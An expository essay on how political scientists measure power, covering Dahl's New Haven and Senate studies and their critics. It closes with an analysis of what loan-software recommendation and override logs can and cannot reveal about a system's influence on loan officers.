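Dahl examined decisions in three issue areas, urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. For each decision, he identified who had proposed the option finally adopted, who had vetoed someone else's proposal, and whose proposals had failed. He counted adopted proposals and vetoes as successes, and ranked the person with the largest share of the successes in an area as its most influential participant. Only a few people in each area had much of this direct influence, and they were mostly different people from one area to the next.

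This ranking depends on how often people try. Suppose a mayor has 20 successes and 15 defeats, a banker has 5 successes and no defeats, and everyone else has 15 successes between them. The mayor has half of the 40 successes and the banker an eighth, although the banker has never lost. We can't tell from either the shares or the success rates what would have happened if the mayor or the banker had not taken part.

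Unlike the 1958 test, the count doesn't require any conflict. A veto implies that someone disagreed, but a proposal may pass because everyone already wanted it. A mayor who puts such a proposal on the agenda gets the same credit as one who persuades a hostile council to pass one.

Nelson Polsby's *Community Power and Political Theory* (1963), which Dahl described as a companion volume to his own, contains the best-known argument for studying power through actual decisions. Polsby thought researchers should observe decisions directly or reconstruct them from documents, interviews and newspapers. Hunter had asked well-informed people who was powerful, but they might be wrong. Assuming that the rich are powerful would answer the question before the research began. Polsby argued that direct conflict comes closest to an experimental test of people's capacity to affect outcomes.

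Studying what people did is clearly better than studying what others think of them, but comparing it to an experiment is too generous. An experimenter would have the mayor push for some proposals and stay out of others, then compare the results. In a dispute, everyone pushes at once, so we learn which side was stronger but not whether it needed any particular person to win.

It is also hard to reconstruct how a decision was made. Dahl rejected the idea of a secret cabal of businessmen partly because none of the fifty prominent citizens he interviewed had hinted at one. In *C. Wright Mills, Power Structure Research*, a defense of Hunter and Mills, Domhoff (2007) replies that researchers can seldom be confident about who won without archives or later revelations, because politicians have to claim credit and obscure what they did to be re-elected. Domhoff restudied New Haven using new interviews,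 the interviews Dahl had shared with him, and documents that Dahl never had. The papers of Mayor Richard Lee and his main aide, which became available decades later, convinced Domhoff that Yale had done more to get the city its federal money than even he had thought. Domhoff has his own theory to defend, that landowners who want growth run American cities, but his point about records would hold even if that theory were wrong.

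### The argument for contested cases

Polsby's reasoning, put in Dahl's terms, goes roughly like this:

1. A has power over B only if A gets B to do something B would not otherwise do.
2. If B already wanted the same result as A, B would have acted the same way without A.
3. So when A and B want the same result, getting it is no evidence that A has power over B.
4. Evidence of A's power over B therefore has to come from cases in which they disagree.

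The argument is attractive because it is easier to find out what people prefer than what they would have done otherwise. Suppose a council member tells reporters that she will vote against a stadium, then votes for it after meeting the mayor. The chance that she would have voted for it without the meeting, p₂, was probably low, so the mayor's M may be close to 1. If she had campaigned for the stadium, p₂ was already high and the mayor could have added very little. A loan officer's override also shows disagreement, at least between her judgment and the recommendation.

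People often fail to do things they want to do. Suppose forty neighbors would all like to clean up the local park, but none of them acts until another neighbor knocks on doors and sets a date. All forty then turn up. The organizer got them to do something they would not otherwise have done, even though nobody disagreed about doing it.

People also do things they don't want to do. A council member who hates the stadium may have intended to vote for it before she met the mayor, because her constituents like it. If she votes yes after the meeting, a researcher who knows only her opinion of the stadium will wrongly conclude that the mayor changed her vote. Her earlier intention is better evidence of his power over her than her opinion is.

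The last step of the argument doesn't follow either. Even if a result both sides wanted isn't evidence of power, there may be other evidence when people agree. A researcher might know what B intended before A spoke to him, or have similar cases in which A did nothing.

### When somebody produced the agreement

The argument takes B's preferences as given, but A may have caused them. In January, three of the nine members of a city council want a stadium. A developer spends the spring showing the other six around stadiums in other cities, and in June the council approves the stadium 9 to 0. No one disagrees at the vote, but six members have changed their minds since January, quite possibly because of the developer.

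Dahl had already discussed this objection in 1958. He saw in Mills's work the possibility of a "false consensus", in which people sincerely adopt an elite's goals because the elite has manipulated them. He answered that if such a consensus can never break, nobody could tell the rulers from the ruled, and if it can, then at some point as opinions form, one group proposes and vetoes while the rest respond. Researchers should look for that point, which for the stadium means studying the spring as well as the June vote.

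This is a good answer for the stadium, where someone can find out what the members thought in January. But Dahl was wrong that nobody can tell who influenced whom when a consensus is unbroken. Suppose nobody in a town has heard of the stadium plan, and the developer mails a brochure to half of the households, chosen at random. Later, 70% of the people who got the brochure want a stadium, compared with 50% of those who didn't, and the rest of both groups are indifferent. The brochure raised support by 20 percentage points, although nobody ever opposed the developer.

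The political theorist Steven Lukes centered *Power: A Radical View* (1974) on how power shapes what people want. If A can get B to want what A wants, B will have no grievance, and a researcher looking for disputes or even complaints will find nothing. In *Power and luck*, Lukes and LaDawn Haglund argue that power is "at its most effective when least accessible to observation". They describe censorship as the simplest way to shape what people believe, and people may also stop wanting what they think they can't have. One of their examples comes from Thomas Frank's book on the politics of Kansas. Republicans often presented the repeal of the estate tax as a way to help small farmers, though farm properties were a tiny share of the assets taxed each year and the very rich gained by far the most.

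The Kansas example suggests that a researcher can investigate such cases by checking whether people's beliefs are true. But if a farmer's belief about the estate tax is false, the researcher still has to find out who caused it, and whether the farmer would have opposed the tax anyway.

Comparing similar places may help with this. Lukes relied on Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution, in which the steel town of Gary, Indiana, acted against its dirty air more than a decade after neighboring East Chicago. East Chicago gives a rough idea of what Gary might otherwise have done. Baldwin objects that Lukes repeatedly assumes the steelworkers could have had cleaner air without losing their jobs. If their jobs were at risk, comparing the two towns can't rule out that they kept quiet because they preferred dirty air to unemployment, without anyone manipulating their wants.

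In *Who Governs?*, Dahl wrote that leaders shape voters' preferences as well as respond to them. He thought that direct evidence probably could not settle which was happening in New Haven, so he suggested checking whether the leaders agreed with one another. If they all want the same thing, citizens hear about few alternatives and the leaders can pool their resources to win them over, but leaders who compete for support can counter what the others say. A dispute between two leaders can therefore be evidence about how the voters came to agree, even if no voter ever disagrees with either leader.

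### Winning by luck

Even in a real dispute, the winner may not have affected the result. *Power and luck* quotes Brian Barry's definition of luck as "the probability of getting what you want without trying". Decisiveness is how much trying increases that probability, so the two add up to the chance of success when you try. If the response in Dahl's measure is getting what you want, luck is p₂ and decisiveness is M.

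Suppose a committee of five needs three yes votes to pass a proposal. One member, Anna, wants every proposal to pass, and not trying means staying home. Her luck is the chance that at least three of the other four vote yes. Her decisiveness is the chance that exactly two do, since only then does her vote make the difference. If each of the others votes yes with the same probability, independently of the rest, the results are:

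| Chance that each other member votes yes | Luck | Decisiveness | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9477 | 0.0486 | 0.9963 |
| 50% | 0.3125 | 0.3750 | 0.6875 |
| 10% | 0.0037 | 0.0486 | 0.0523 |

Anna wins more than 99% of the time on a committee with friendly colleagues and about 5% of the time on one with hostile colleagues. Her vote decides the outcome equally often on both committees, roughly once in twenty votes.

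Looking only at contested votes doesn't solve the problem. On the friendly committee, the other four all vote yes about 66% of the time. In the remaining votes, at least one of them opposes her, but she still wins 99% of the time, and her own vote decides the outcome only 14% of the time.

Dahl's 1958 test requires decisions in which the elite's preferences run counter to those of any other likely group. It may be this strict to ensure that the elite has no allies who could win the dispute for it. If every other group is opposed, the elite's luck (its chance of getting what it wants without trying) should be close to zero, and a high rate of success has to come mostly from its decisiveness (the difference its own efforts make). The disadvantage is that few decisions in a real city set one group against all the others.

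Barry distinguishes power from decisiveness. He thinks an actor has more power the more opposition he can overcome, so Anna has the same power in every row of the table, because she always has one vote and needs two allies. If she had three votes out of seven and needed four to win, she would need only one ally and so would have more power, even if her colleagues always agreed with her and the extra votes never mattered. *Power and luck* applies the distinction to countries. If Mexico's interests happen to coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful.

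The political scientist Keith Dowding used this idea to argue that capitalists are often "systematically lucky", meaning that society's structure gets them what they want without them acting. They may also be powerful, but he thought the difference between luck and power would appear when someone challenged their interests, since only the powerful could respond. This is a strong version of the case for looking at conflict, because it treats conflict as a test of an ability people may have without using.

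Lukes and Haglund reply that capitalists constrain politicians simply by doing business, since a government's chances of re-election depend heavily on capitalists' behavior. They also think "luck" is a strange explanation for public policy matching a group's interests for decades. They are right that such a match needs explaining, but it doesn't show that the group caused it. Comparing the Scandinavian countries with others that have different political histories could help, as Lukes and Haglund suggest.

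### Disputes that never surface

Bachrach and Baratz's main objection, made in 1962, was that *Who Governs?* counted who proposed and vetoed things but ignored people who could keep an issue from coming up at all. They admit that such a "nondecision" can't be seen, but say that a researcher can still observe a grievance nobody has raised in public. Their example comes from Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman's study of a small town given the pseudonym Springdale. Its school administrators had serious complaints but kept them to themselves, because the town's leaders held rural values and settled everything by unanimous vote. A researcher who only counted proposals would have missed these complaints, but could have learned what the administrators wanted by interviewing them.

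This kind of silence also makes the disputes that do surface a misleading measure of power. Suppose a city's landowners and its neighborhood groups disagree about 100 matters, and the neighborhoods would win 30 if they fought over all of them. Because fighting is expensive, they raise only the 40 with the best prospects and win 24. The landowners win the other 16, or 40%, and look like the weaker side, although they would have won 70% if the neighborhoods had fought over everything.

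The bias can also go the other way. If the landowners quietly drop the projects they expect to lose, their record will make them look stronger than they are. Dahl recognizes this danger by requiring a fair sample, but a fair sample of public disputes isn't a fair sample of differences in preference. Sampling those differences fairly would require a list of the matters nobody raised, and it isn't obvious when such a list would be complete.

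The choice of method seems to have affected what researchers found. Merelman, in *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power* (1968), cites a review by John Walton in which researchers who studied decisions tended to find power spread among many groups, while those who asked about reputations tended to find elites. Merelman thought this was only partly because they had looked at different arenas. We can't tell from this pattern which method was more accurate, and researchers may have chosen the method that suited their existing beliefs.

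### Concept or measure

In the thirty years after Lukes's 1974 book, it became common to describe Dahl's view of power as "one-dimensional", with control of the agenda as a second dimension or "face" of power and the shaping of wants as a third. Baldwin argues that this description confuses Dahl's concept of power with a way of measuring it. Bachrach and Baratz never cited Dahl's 1957 article, and their objection concerned only one of six operational measures in *Who Governs?*. Lukes used "view" to mean a way of identifying real cases of power, which Baldwin thinks is also an operational measure. He adds that "one-dimensional" is an odd description of Dahl, who had once worked out how to distinguish some 14,000 types of influence.

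In his 2015 answer, according to Baldwin, Lukes conceded that the 1957 concept covers all three faces, but argued that it was too broad to be what "actually drove the research of *Who Governs?*". Lukes wants a concept of power to guide researchers toward questions. He also rejected equating his "views" with operational measures, and compared his distinction to John Rawls's between a concept and rival conceptions of it. Baldwin replies that researchers can get their questions from anywhere, including love, hate and curiosity, and that a definition should contain as little as possible. He also notes that Dahl named the 1957 article as the conceptual basis of *Who Governs?*.

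Baldwin is right that Dahl's definition, as it stands, covers power exercised without open conflict. If a council chairman keeps a rent control bill off the agenda when the members would have passed it, he has got them to do something they would not otherwise have done. The same is true of a developer who changes what the members want.

But Dahl's count was narrower than his definition. He ranked New Haven's leaders by their successful proposals and vetoes, so the ranking would have been the same whether or not someone had kept a dozen other proposals from being made. His other five measures don't fill this gap. They included tracing the backgrounds of city officeholders and surveying voters about their part in local affairs, which helps show who took part but not whose actions changed a result. So Lukes has a point when he asks what actually drove the research, but the remedy is a better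 measure, and adding more to the concept, as he proposes, wouldn't supply one. In 1974 he added the requirement that power harm the interests of the person subject to it, but in 2005 he called this a mistake, giving seat belts, teaching and parenting as counterexamples.

Winning a dispute is still a good sign of A's power when a researcher knows what B intended to do before A acted, and knows that A had no allies who would have won without him. But a lack of disputes doesn't show that nobody has power. A council that passes everything 9 to 0 may have nine members who each made up their own minds, or one member whom the other eight follow.

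## When agreement hides who influenced whom

In 1956, Dahl, James March and David Nasatir tried to rank United States senators by their influence on the Senate's decisions. They used roll-call votes, which show whether a senator was on the winning side but not why. He may have persuaded the majority, or he may have predicted how it would vote and joined it.

### Ranking the senators

The study covered the 34 senators who held office continuously from early 1946 to late 1954. The three researchers took the votes from the *Congressional Quarterly Almanac* and ranked the senators separately for foreign policy and for tax and economic policy. Dahl kept subjects apart because people who lead on one may not lead on another. Floyd Hunter had asked leaders in Atlanta which ten people on a list of forty they would choose to decide on a community project. The answers suggested that a small group ran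 the city, but Hunter hadn't asked whether the same ten would lead on taxes, schools and attracting new industry.

The researchers used each senator's vote in place of what he had done before it, because reconstructing those earlier actions for even one session would have been exceptionally difficult.

Dahl's combined measure of a senator's support and opposition, which he calls M\*, then becomes the share of bills that passed among those a senator supported, minus the share that passed among those he opposed. Dahl and his colleagues used a more complicated measure that compared senators in pairs. For each pair, they sorted the bills into four groups according to how the two had voted, and calculated what share of each group passed. The shares for Walter George of Georgia and William Knowland of California might have looked like this (the numbers are invented):

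| | George in favor | George opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Knowland in favor | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Knowland opposed | 0.7 | 0.2 |

George's support adds 0.5 to a bill's chances whether Knowland is for it (0.9 − 0.4) or against it (0.7 − 0.2). Knowland's support adds 0.2 whether George is for it or against it, so George ranks higher. In the ordinary case, where neither senator's support hurts a bill, we get the same ranking by comparing a bill's chances when only George supports it (0.7) with its chances when only Knowland does (0.4). The ranking of any two senators then depends only on the bills they disagreed about.

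The researchers also ignored minus signs, so a senator whose support made bills less likely to pass would rank equal to one whose support helped them by the same amount. This may have mattered, since Dahl mentions that at least one senator seemed to have such negative power on some issues.

With 34 senators there are 561 possible pairs, but the researchers tabulated only 158 (28%) for foreign policy and 206 (37%) for taxes. Dahl doesn't explain how they chose the pairs. Ranking all 34 senators from only some of the pairs requires assuming that if George outranks Knowland and Knowland outranks a third senator, then George outranks the third senator too. This always holds for M\*, which gives each senator a single number, but it can fail for the paired measure because each pair disagreed about a different set of bills.

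Tabulating every pair would have removed the need for that assumption, but Riker points out that Dahl's measure would still consider only two people at a time. If a majority leader had told both George and Knowland how to vote, their table would not show it.

George ranked first on taxes and near the top on foreign policy, where Carl Hayden of Arizona ranked first. Only George, Clyde Hoey and Burnet Maybank were in the high-influence group on both subjects. Six senators had high influence on taxes and low influence on foreign policy, among them Pat McCarran of Nevada, who ranked last on foreign policy. Dahl found the rankings roughly consistent with general knowledge of the Senate. This is only slight reassurance, because general knowledge of who is influential may also come from noticing who wins.

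### The chameleon

Suppose the Senate votes on ten bills. Senator Gray has no opinion about any of them. Before each vote, he guesses which side will win and votes with it. Senator Bell campaigns for five of the bills and against the other five, and bills 3 and 4 would have failed if she hadn't persuaded several colleagues to vote for them.

| Bill | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
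| Result | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Gray | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Bell | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |

All six bills that Gray voted for passed, and none of the four he voted against did. His M\* is 1 − 0 = 1, the highest possible score. Four of the five bills that Bell supported passed, and so did two of the five she opposed, so her M\* is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Gray's score is more than twice Bell's, even though Bell changed two results and Gray changed none.

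The paired measure has the same flaw. Gray and Bell disagreed about bills 5, 6 and 7. The two that Gray supported passed and the one that Bell supported failed, so the measure ranks Gray above her. It cannot rank any colleague above Gray, because the Senate's decision matches his position in every disagreement.

Even if Gray had guessed wrong on bill 6 and voted against it, his M\* would have been 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, twice Bell's.

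Dahl calls a senator like Gray a chameleon. He writes that common sense tells us the Senate has power over this senator, while he has none over the other senators. The Senate does influence Gray, as a recommendation may influence a loan officer who always follows it, but the ranking credits Gray with influencing the Senate.

A moderate senator could match Gray's score without guessing, because he shares the majority's opinions. *Power and luck* quotes Keith Dowding's definition of power as the probability of getting what you want if you act, taken over all the possible worlds that differ from ours only in what everyone else prefers. If the other senators changed their minds, the moderate would start to lose, and we would see that he had been lucky. But Gray would change his votes along with theirs and keep winning, so a researcher who checked his record under several different Senates might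 conclude that he had great power. To avoid this mistake, the researcher has to know that Gray never wanted any of the results.

### The satellite

Dahl's "satellite" is a chameleon who follows one person instead of the majority. His example is Hoey and George. According to Dahl, nearly every experienced observer thought George was the most powerful senator on both foreign policy and taxes. Dahl supposes that Hoey always followed George and never took a position of his own, though he stresses that he has no evidence for this. If Hoey did this, he would rank as high as George despite influencing nobody.

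Collecting more votes wouldn't help to separate Hoey and George if they voted the same way on every bill. Their M\* would be identical, and so would their comparisons with every other senator. The researchers couldn't compare the two senators with each other, because that comparison uses only the bills they disagreed about. A dated letter in which Hoey asked George how to vote might be enough to break the tie.

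### Watching senators before the vote

Dahl thought the chameleon was easy to deal with in principle. A researcher who had watched the senators before the roll call could count guessing as doing nothing. M\* uses only the bills a senator worked for or against, so it would leave out the bills the chameleon guessed about.

Suppose that, on another ten bills, Gray correctly guesses the outcomes of six, of which three pass and three fail. He works for two of the others and against the remaining two, and one bill in each pair passes. Over all ten bills, four of the five he votes for pass and one of the five he votes against does, so M\* = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Over the four he worked on, M\* = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the correction removes all of his apparent influence.

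If Gray guessed about every bill, the correction would remove them all, and his M\* would be undefined instead of zero. That is probably right, because a researcher who has never seen Gray try to influence anyone knows that he didn't use any power, but not what would have happened if he had tried.

Dahl doubted that anyone would get enough of the observations this requires. The Senate is relatively visible and keeps good records over long periods, so he asked which other institutions were likely to have such data if the Senate didn't.

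Dahl's remedy also works only if chameleons wait until the last moment to take a position. A senator who can tell in January that a bill will pass in March can announce his support in January and spend February making speeches for it. An observer who recorded everything the senator did before the vote would conclude that he had worked for the bill. To find out whether the speeches made any difference, the observer would also need to know how the other senators intended to vote before hearing him.

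### A bill that nobody sends

A chameleon, who takes whatever position he expects to win, looks powerful without influencing anyone. Someone can also have a lot of influence that leaves no trace, because other people comply before he acts.

Suppose the chairman of a congressional committee wants to raise farm subsidies. Everyone knows that the President opposes this, and the chairman doesn't have the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, so he sets his draft bill aside. The President hasn't vetoed the bill or threatened to, and may never have heard of it. But the chairman would have sent it to a President who liked subsidies.

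The political scientist Carl Friedrich described this kind of influence in 1937 and called it the rule of anticipated reactions. One of his examples was a remark by Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior British Foreign Office official, that public opinion had forced the office to change its policy only once, in a dispute over Venezuela. Friedrich thought Crowe was overlooking most of the public's influence. Officials discussed almost daily how Parliament and the public would react to their plans, and by predicting this correctly they avoided reversing themselves.

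Friedrich suggested that a group that has once visibly forced a decision to change probably also influences many decisions in which nothing visible happens. This seems right, but the reversal doesn't reveal how many. The Venezuela dispute shows that the public could make the Foreign Office back down, but it doesn't show how many other policies officials dropped because they feared being forced to back down again.

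Counting vetoes has the same problem. A President who vetoes nothing in four years may have a Congress that agrees with him, or one that has given up sending him bills he dislikes. Similarly, a loan officer may stop overriding recommendations because the bank has trained its system on her earlier overrides.

Dahl's 1957 measure doesn't distinguish these two Congresses either, if the act is a veto threat. Suppose the chairman would drop the subsidy bill with a probability of 0.9 whether or not the President threatened to veto it, because everyone already knows what the President thinks. The M of the threat is then 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. This is correct, since a threat would add nothing, but it leaves out the President's known views, which are the main reason the bill was dropped.

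### The king and the courtier

Dahl returned to the problem in his encyclopedia article *Power* (1968), using the example of a senator who regularly votes as he thinks the President would like. The senator does this because he may lose his next election and would then want the President to appoint him to a federal court. The President hasn't asked for his vote or promised him anything. If a cause has to come before its effect, nothing this President did caused the votes. Their immediate cause is the senator's expectation of a reward, which he may have picked up from political lore before the President took office.

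If we look only at acts, the senator even seems to have power over the President, since his loyal votes lead the President to appoint him. By the same reasoning, a courtier who pleases a king and receives a dukedom controls the king. Dahl accepts that the courtier does exercise power here. But the king has power too, because he can grant or withhold the dukedom, and so the courtier obeys him without the king having to do anything. The paradox comes from describing only the power that somebody exercises.

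Dahl suggests intention as one way to distinguish exercising power from merely having it. A exercises power if he shows that his next action will depend on B's. A merely has power if B attributes such an intention to him and acts accordingly. To study power that is merely held, a researcher would in principle need to look only at B's beliefs. Dahl recognized that if everyone in a political system has different beliefs about what other people intend, the researcher could find as many power structures as there are people.

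There is still the question of how a belief about A produces obedience. Samuel and Zelditch (1986), in *Expectations, Shared Awareness, and Power*, describe the kind of decision theory that Nagel used to explain Friedrich's rule. B complies if

(chance of a reward × its value) + (chance of a penalty × its cost) > what B loses by complying

Both chances are B's own estimates of what A would do. Suppose the senator would lose 10 units of whatever he cares about by voting for a bill he dislikes, and a judgeship is worth 100. If he thinks voting for the bill gives him a 15% chance of the judgeship, the expected reward is 15, so he votes for it. If he thinks the chance is 5%, the expected reward is 5, so he votes against it. The President does nothing in either case, and only the senator's estimate differs.

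A can make a similar calculation about B. He has no reason to threaten someone who will comply anyway, or to make demands that aren't worth the effort of enforcing. Samuel and Zelditch assume that open demands, promises and threats are needed mainly when one party misjudges what the other expects. In their account, power grows and becomes less visible as the parties get to know each other. They present this as an intuition that a good theory of power should explain, so it isn't evidence that real relationships develop this way. If they are right, the threats that researchers can count are an unrepresentative sample of power, because such threats come disproportionately from people who have only just met or have misjudged each other.

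### Preferences instead of acts

In 1968, Nagel argued that Dahl's conditions for a power relation exclude both anticipated reactions and influence through the manipulation of information. For example, an aide may change a decision through an omission, such as leaving an awkward report out of the President's morning papers.

The economist John Harsanyi had extended Dahl's measure to include what A gives up to influence B and what B would give up by refusing. Nagel first proposed modifying Harsanyi's version to allow directly for the excluded kinds of influence. In his 1975 book *The Descriptive Analysis of Power*, he instead defined power as a causal relation between A's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself, without referring to any act by A.

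If we write this in the form of Dahl's measure, it becomes

preference M = P(outcome, given that A wants it) − P(outcome, given that A does not want it)

Suppose committee chairmen drop 90 of 100 subsidy bills under Presidents who want them dropped, and 20 of 100 under Presidents who don't. M calculated from the Presidents' preferences is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, although M calculated from veto threats was zero. We have to rule out confounding before we can read the 0.7 as the Presidents' power, since voters who elect a President opposed to subsidies may also elect a Congress opposed to them.

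According to Baldwin, Dahl thought the main advantage of this change, which he adopted in 1976, was that it made Friedrich's rule easier to take into account. Baldwin considers it the only fundamental revision in the six editions of *Modern Political Analysis*, published between 1963 and 2003. It makes the definition broader in one respect and narrower in another. It includes the President who never had to act, but excludes effects that the 1957 measure would count even though nobody wanted them one way or the other, such as a run on the banks after a President's careless remark. The revision therefore doesn't really fit Steven Lukes's argument that Dahl kept revising his definition because he found the original too broad.

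Nagel's definition also gives the right result for chameleons. If Senator Gray had privately wanted some of the ten bills to fail, he would still have voted with the winning side and the results would have been the same, so his preference M is zero. But a researcher who takes his votes as evidence of what he wanted will again get a score of 1. The definition shows why that score is wrong, but it doesn't make the mistake easier to avoid.

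The main drawback of looking at preferences instead of acts is that preferences are harder to observe. An act usually has a date, and often witnesses. A President who says he was always against a bill may only be taking credit for its failure, and one who says nothing may be opposed or indifferent. A veto of a similar bill two years earlier is better evidence, but he may have changed his mind since. Experiments are also harder, because a researcher can randomly choose which legislators receive a letter from the President, but not which Presidents want higher subsidies.

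B can also misjudge what A wants, and he acts on that judgment. Suppose chairmen expected every President to veto subsidy bills, and dropped 90% of them no matter who was in office. Each chairman would sincerely say that he dropped his bill because of the President. But the preference M would be 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, because chairmen would drop bills as often under Presidents who wanted them as under Presidents who didn't. The better B is at predicting A's reactions, the more power A has by this definition, even if A's resources stay the same.

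If a bill was never sent to the President, the most useful evidence is therefore probably in the chairman's files rather than the President's. The chairman's files may contain the draft, a count of the votes available to override a veto, and a memo telling his staff why he is giving up. If he gives both the expected veto and a recovery in farm prices as reasons, a researcher still has to find out whether he would have dropped the bill because of farm prices alone.

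## What a log of recommendations and overrides records

A bank that uses software to recommend loan decisions keeps better records than Dahl had for the Senate. The software stores every recommendation, when it appeared on the loan officer's screen, and what she then decided. So we have a dated record of the act w and the response x for every application. To calculate the software's power over the officer, we also need to know what she would have decided without the recommendation.

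### The fields a complete log would have

Software differs between banks, so the last column of this table is only a rough guide.

| Field | Use in Dahl's measure | Usually in the log? |
|---|---|---|
| The officer's view before she sees the recommendation | Her unassisted decision, needed for p₂ | No |
| The recommendation | The act w | Yes |
| The time of each entry | The time lag between w and x | Yes, except for the officer's first view |
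| The officer's final decision | The response x | Yes |
| Her reasons | Evidence that w did or did not lead to x | Often only for overrides |
| What took effect | The outcome | Often in a separate system, such as payments |

The officer's own view is usually missing from the log because the recommendation is already on the screen when she opens the application. Asking her to enter a decision first would take extra time, and the bank probably bought the system to save time. Researchers often do ask for a first answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of how people use AI advice. Twenty of them used a sequential protocol, which typically means that participants answer once before they see the advice and again afterwards.

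Without that field, a researcher may treat the final decision as the officer's own view. An officer who simply copies the recommendation then looks the same as one who read the file and agreed with the recommendation, much as the chameleon looked like an influential senator.

Time stamps help a little because they show whether A acted before B responded, as Dahl requires. In the log described earlier, the recommendation to refuse a loan appeared at 10:02 and the officer granted the loan at 10:09, so this condition is met. But if she had opened the file at 9:45 and made up her mind by 10:00, the recommendation came too late to shape her first view, although it could still have changed her mind. If she opened the file at 10:02, she had no chance to form her own view first. It is therefore worth logging when she opened the file too.

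Her reasons are useful when they mention a fact the system didn't have, such as a payslip that arrived by email. But if the bank asks for reasons only when she overrides, it collects none for the cases where the recommendation may have changed her mind. She also writes her reasons after deciding, knowing that her manager may read them.

The last field matters because her decision may not be final. A supervisor may reverse it, or the applicant may take a loan from another bank.

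### A log of 1,000 applications

Suppose a log contains 1,000 applications. The system recommends refusing 400 of them and approving 600. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Officer refuses | Officer approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System recommends refusal | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| System recommends approval | 30 | 570 | 600 |
| Total | 410 | 590 | 1,000 |

The officer overrode the system 20 + 30 = 50 times, so her override rate is 5%. Someone might ask what would have happened to the applications without her, to learn how much she matters, or what she would have decided without the system, to learn how much it matters. People can use the override rate to answer only the first question, and only under certain conditions, but they often use it to answer both.

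### What would have happened without the officer

Suppose the bank's rule is that a recommendation takes effect unless someone changes it. Without the officer, the bank would have refused 400 applications and approved 600. She therefore changed 50 outcomes, approving 20 loans that would otherwise have been refused and refusing 30 that would otherwise have been approved.

The log is unusually good evidence because the software stored the recommendation, which is what would have happened without the officer's intervention, before the officer acted. We can count the changes one by one, without comparing different cases as we had to for the President's bills.

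Counting the overrides is also more informative than calculating M. If the officer is now A, the bank is B, and x is the bank refusing a loan, then p₁ = 0.41 and p₂ = 0.40, so M is only 0.01. Her 20 additional approvals cancel most of her 30 additional refusals, and most data would show only this net effect.

The figure of 50 depends on the bank's rule for applications that nobody reviews, which is usually in its procedures and not in the log. If those applications lapse, nobody would have got a loan without the officer, and all 590 approvals depended on her. If a colleague would have reviewed them instead, we need to know what the colleague would have decided. If the colleague would have made the same 50 overrides, the officer changed nothing on that comparison.

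The figure also holds the recommendations fixed. A bank that planned to run the system without officers might have tested it longer or told the developer to make it more cautious, which would have changed the recommendations. So the 50 measures what would have happened if the officer had been away while the bank processed these applications, but not how a bank designed to work without loan officers would treat the same people.

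### What the officer would have decided without the system

Two hypothetical officers, Clara and Dora, work at different banks and produce exactly this log. Without the system, Clara would have made the same decision on every application, while Dora would have refused 200 of the 400 applications that the system recommended refusing and 150 of the 600 that it recommended approving.

| | Final decisions in the log | Clara, unassisted | Dora, unassisted |
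|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals among the 400 | 380 | 380 | 200 |
| Refusals among the 600 | 30 | 30 | 150 |
| Disagreements with the system | 50 | 50 | 350 |

The system has no power over Clara. Recommending refusal raised Dora's rate of refusal from 0.50 to 0.95, so its M is 0.45. Recommending approval raised her rate of approval from 0.75 to 0.95, so its M is 0.20. The recommendations changed at least 180 + 120 = 300 of her decisions. (The number is higher if some of them also pushed her the other way.)

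If recommendations take effect by default at both banks, each officer changed 50 outcomes. Both have an override rate of 5%, but Dora would have disagreed with the system seven times as often if she had decided on her own. A manager who sees the 5% might conclude that the system is good, because an expert rarely disagrees with it, while a critic might conclude that the officer is a rubber stamp. The manager could be right about Clara and the critic about Dora, but neither could tell from these 1,000 rows which officer they were looking at. The override rates that researchers have found in practice don't distinguish between these cases either.

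The overrides are more informative than the agreements. Suppose a recommendation never makes an officer less likely to do what it recommends. If she approved a loan although the system recommended refusal, she would also have approved it with no recommendation. We therefore know her unassisted decision in all 50 overrides. This assumption can fail, since an officer who resents the system may look harder for reasons to approve whatever it recommends refusing, which would be negative power. Even if the assumption holds, we can't infer her unassisted decision in the other 950 cases, and the system may have changed none or all of those decisions.

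Raees and Papangelis similarly argue that if experiments measure only how often people agree with an AI system, researchers can't tell how its advice influenced them, since the person and the system may have reached the same answer independently. Raees and Papangelis are most interested in whether people follow advice when it is correct and reject it when it isn't.

Whether the system's recommendations were right is a separate question from how much power it had. Suppose the system led Dora to refuse 180 people who would never have repaid. Its M would be the same if all 180 would have repaid on time. The bank would also have a hard time finding out which was true, because people who are refused a loan never get to repay it.

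### Why 0.95 minus 0.05 does not settle it

The officer refuses 95% of applications when the system recommends refusal and 5% when it recommends approval. The difference is 0.90, but this may not be the system's M.

One problem is that M compares a recommendation with no recommendation, whereas this comparison is between two opposite recommendations, as M\* compared a senator's support with his opposition. The more serious problem is that the 400 applications and the 600 applications come from different people. The system recommends refusal for applicants with low incomes and missed payments, which the officer can also see. The applicants' finances are therefore a confounder, as popularity was for the President's bills.

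We can split the 0.90 to see how much this matters. Let a be the share of the 400 that the officer would have refused unassisted, and b the share of the 600. Then

0.95 − 0.05 = (0.95 − a) + (a − b) + (b − 0.05)

The first bracket is the effect of recommending refusal. The second is how differently she would have treated the two groups without recommendations. The third is the effect of recommending approval. Ines has the same log as Clara and Dora, but working alone she would have refused 41% of each group.

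| | Effect of recommending refusal | Difference between the applications | Effect of recommending approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Dora | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Ines | 0.54 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.90 |

The total is the same for all three, although the system had no effect on Clara and accounts for all of Ines's 0.90. A log of a million applications would estimate the total more precisely, but it wouldn't help us split the total, because a and b describe decisions that nobody made.

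A researcher who also had the system's scores could compare applications just above and just below its cutoff. These would be nearly alike but get opposite recommendations, which removes most of the confounding. But the result would apply only to borderline applicants, and we still wouldn't know what the officer would have decided with no recommendation.

### Whether a machine can be the actor

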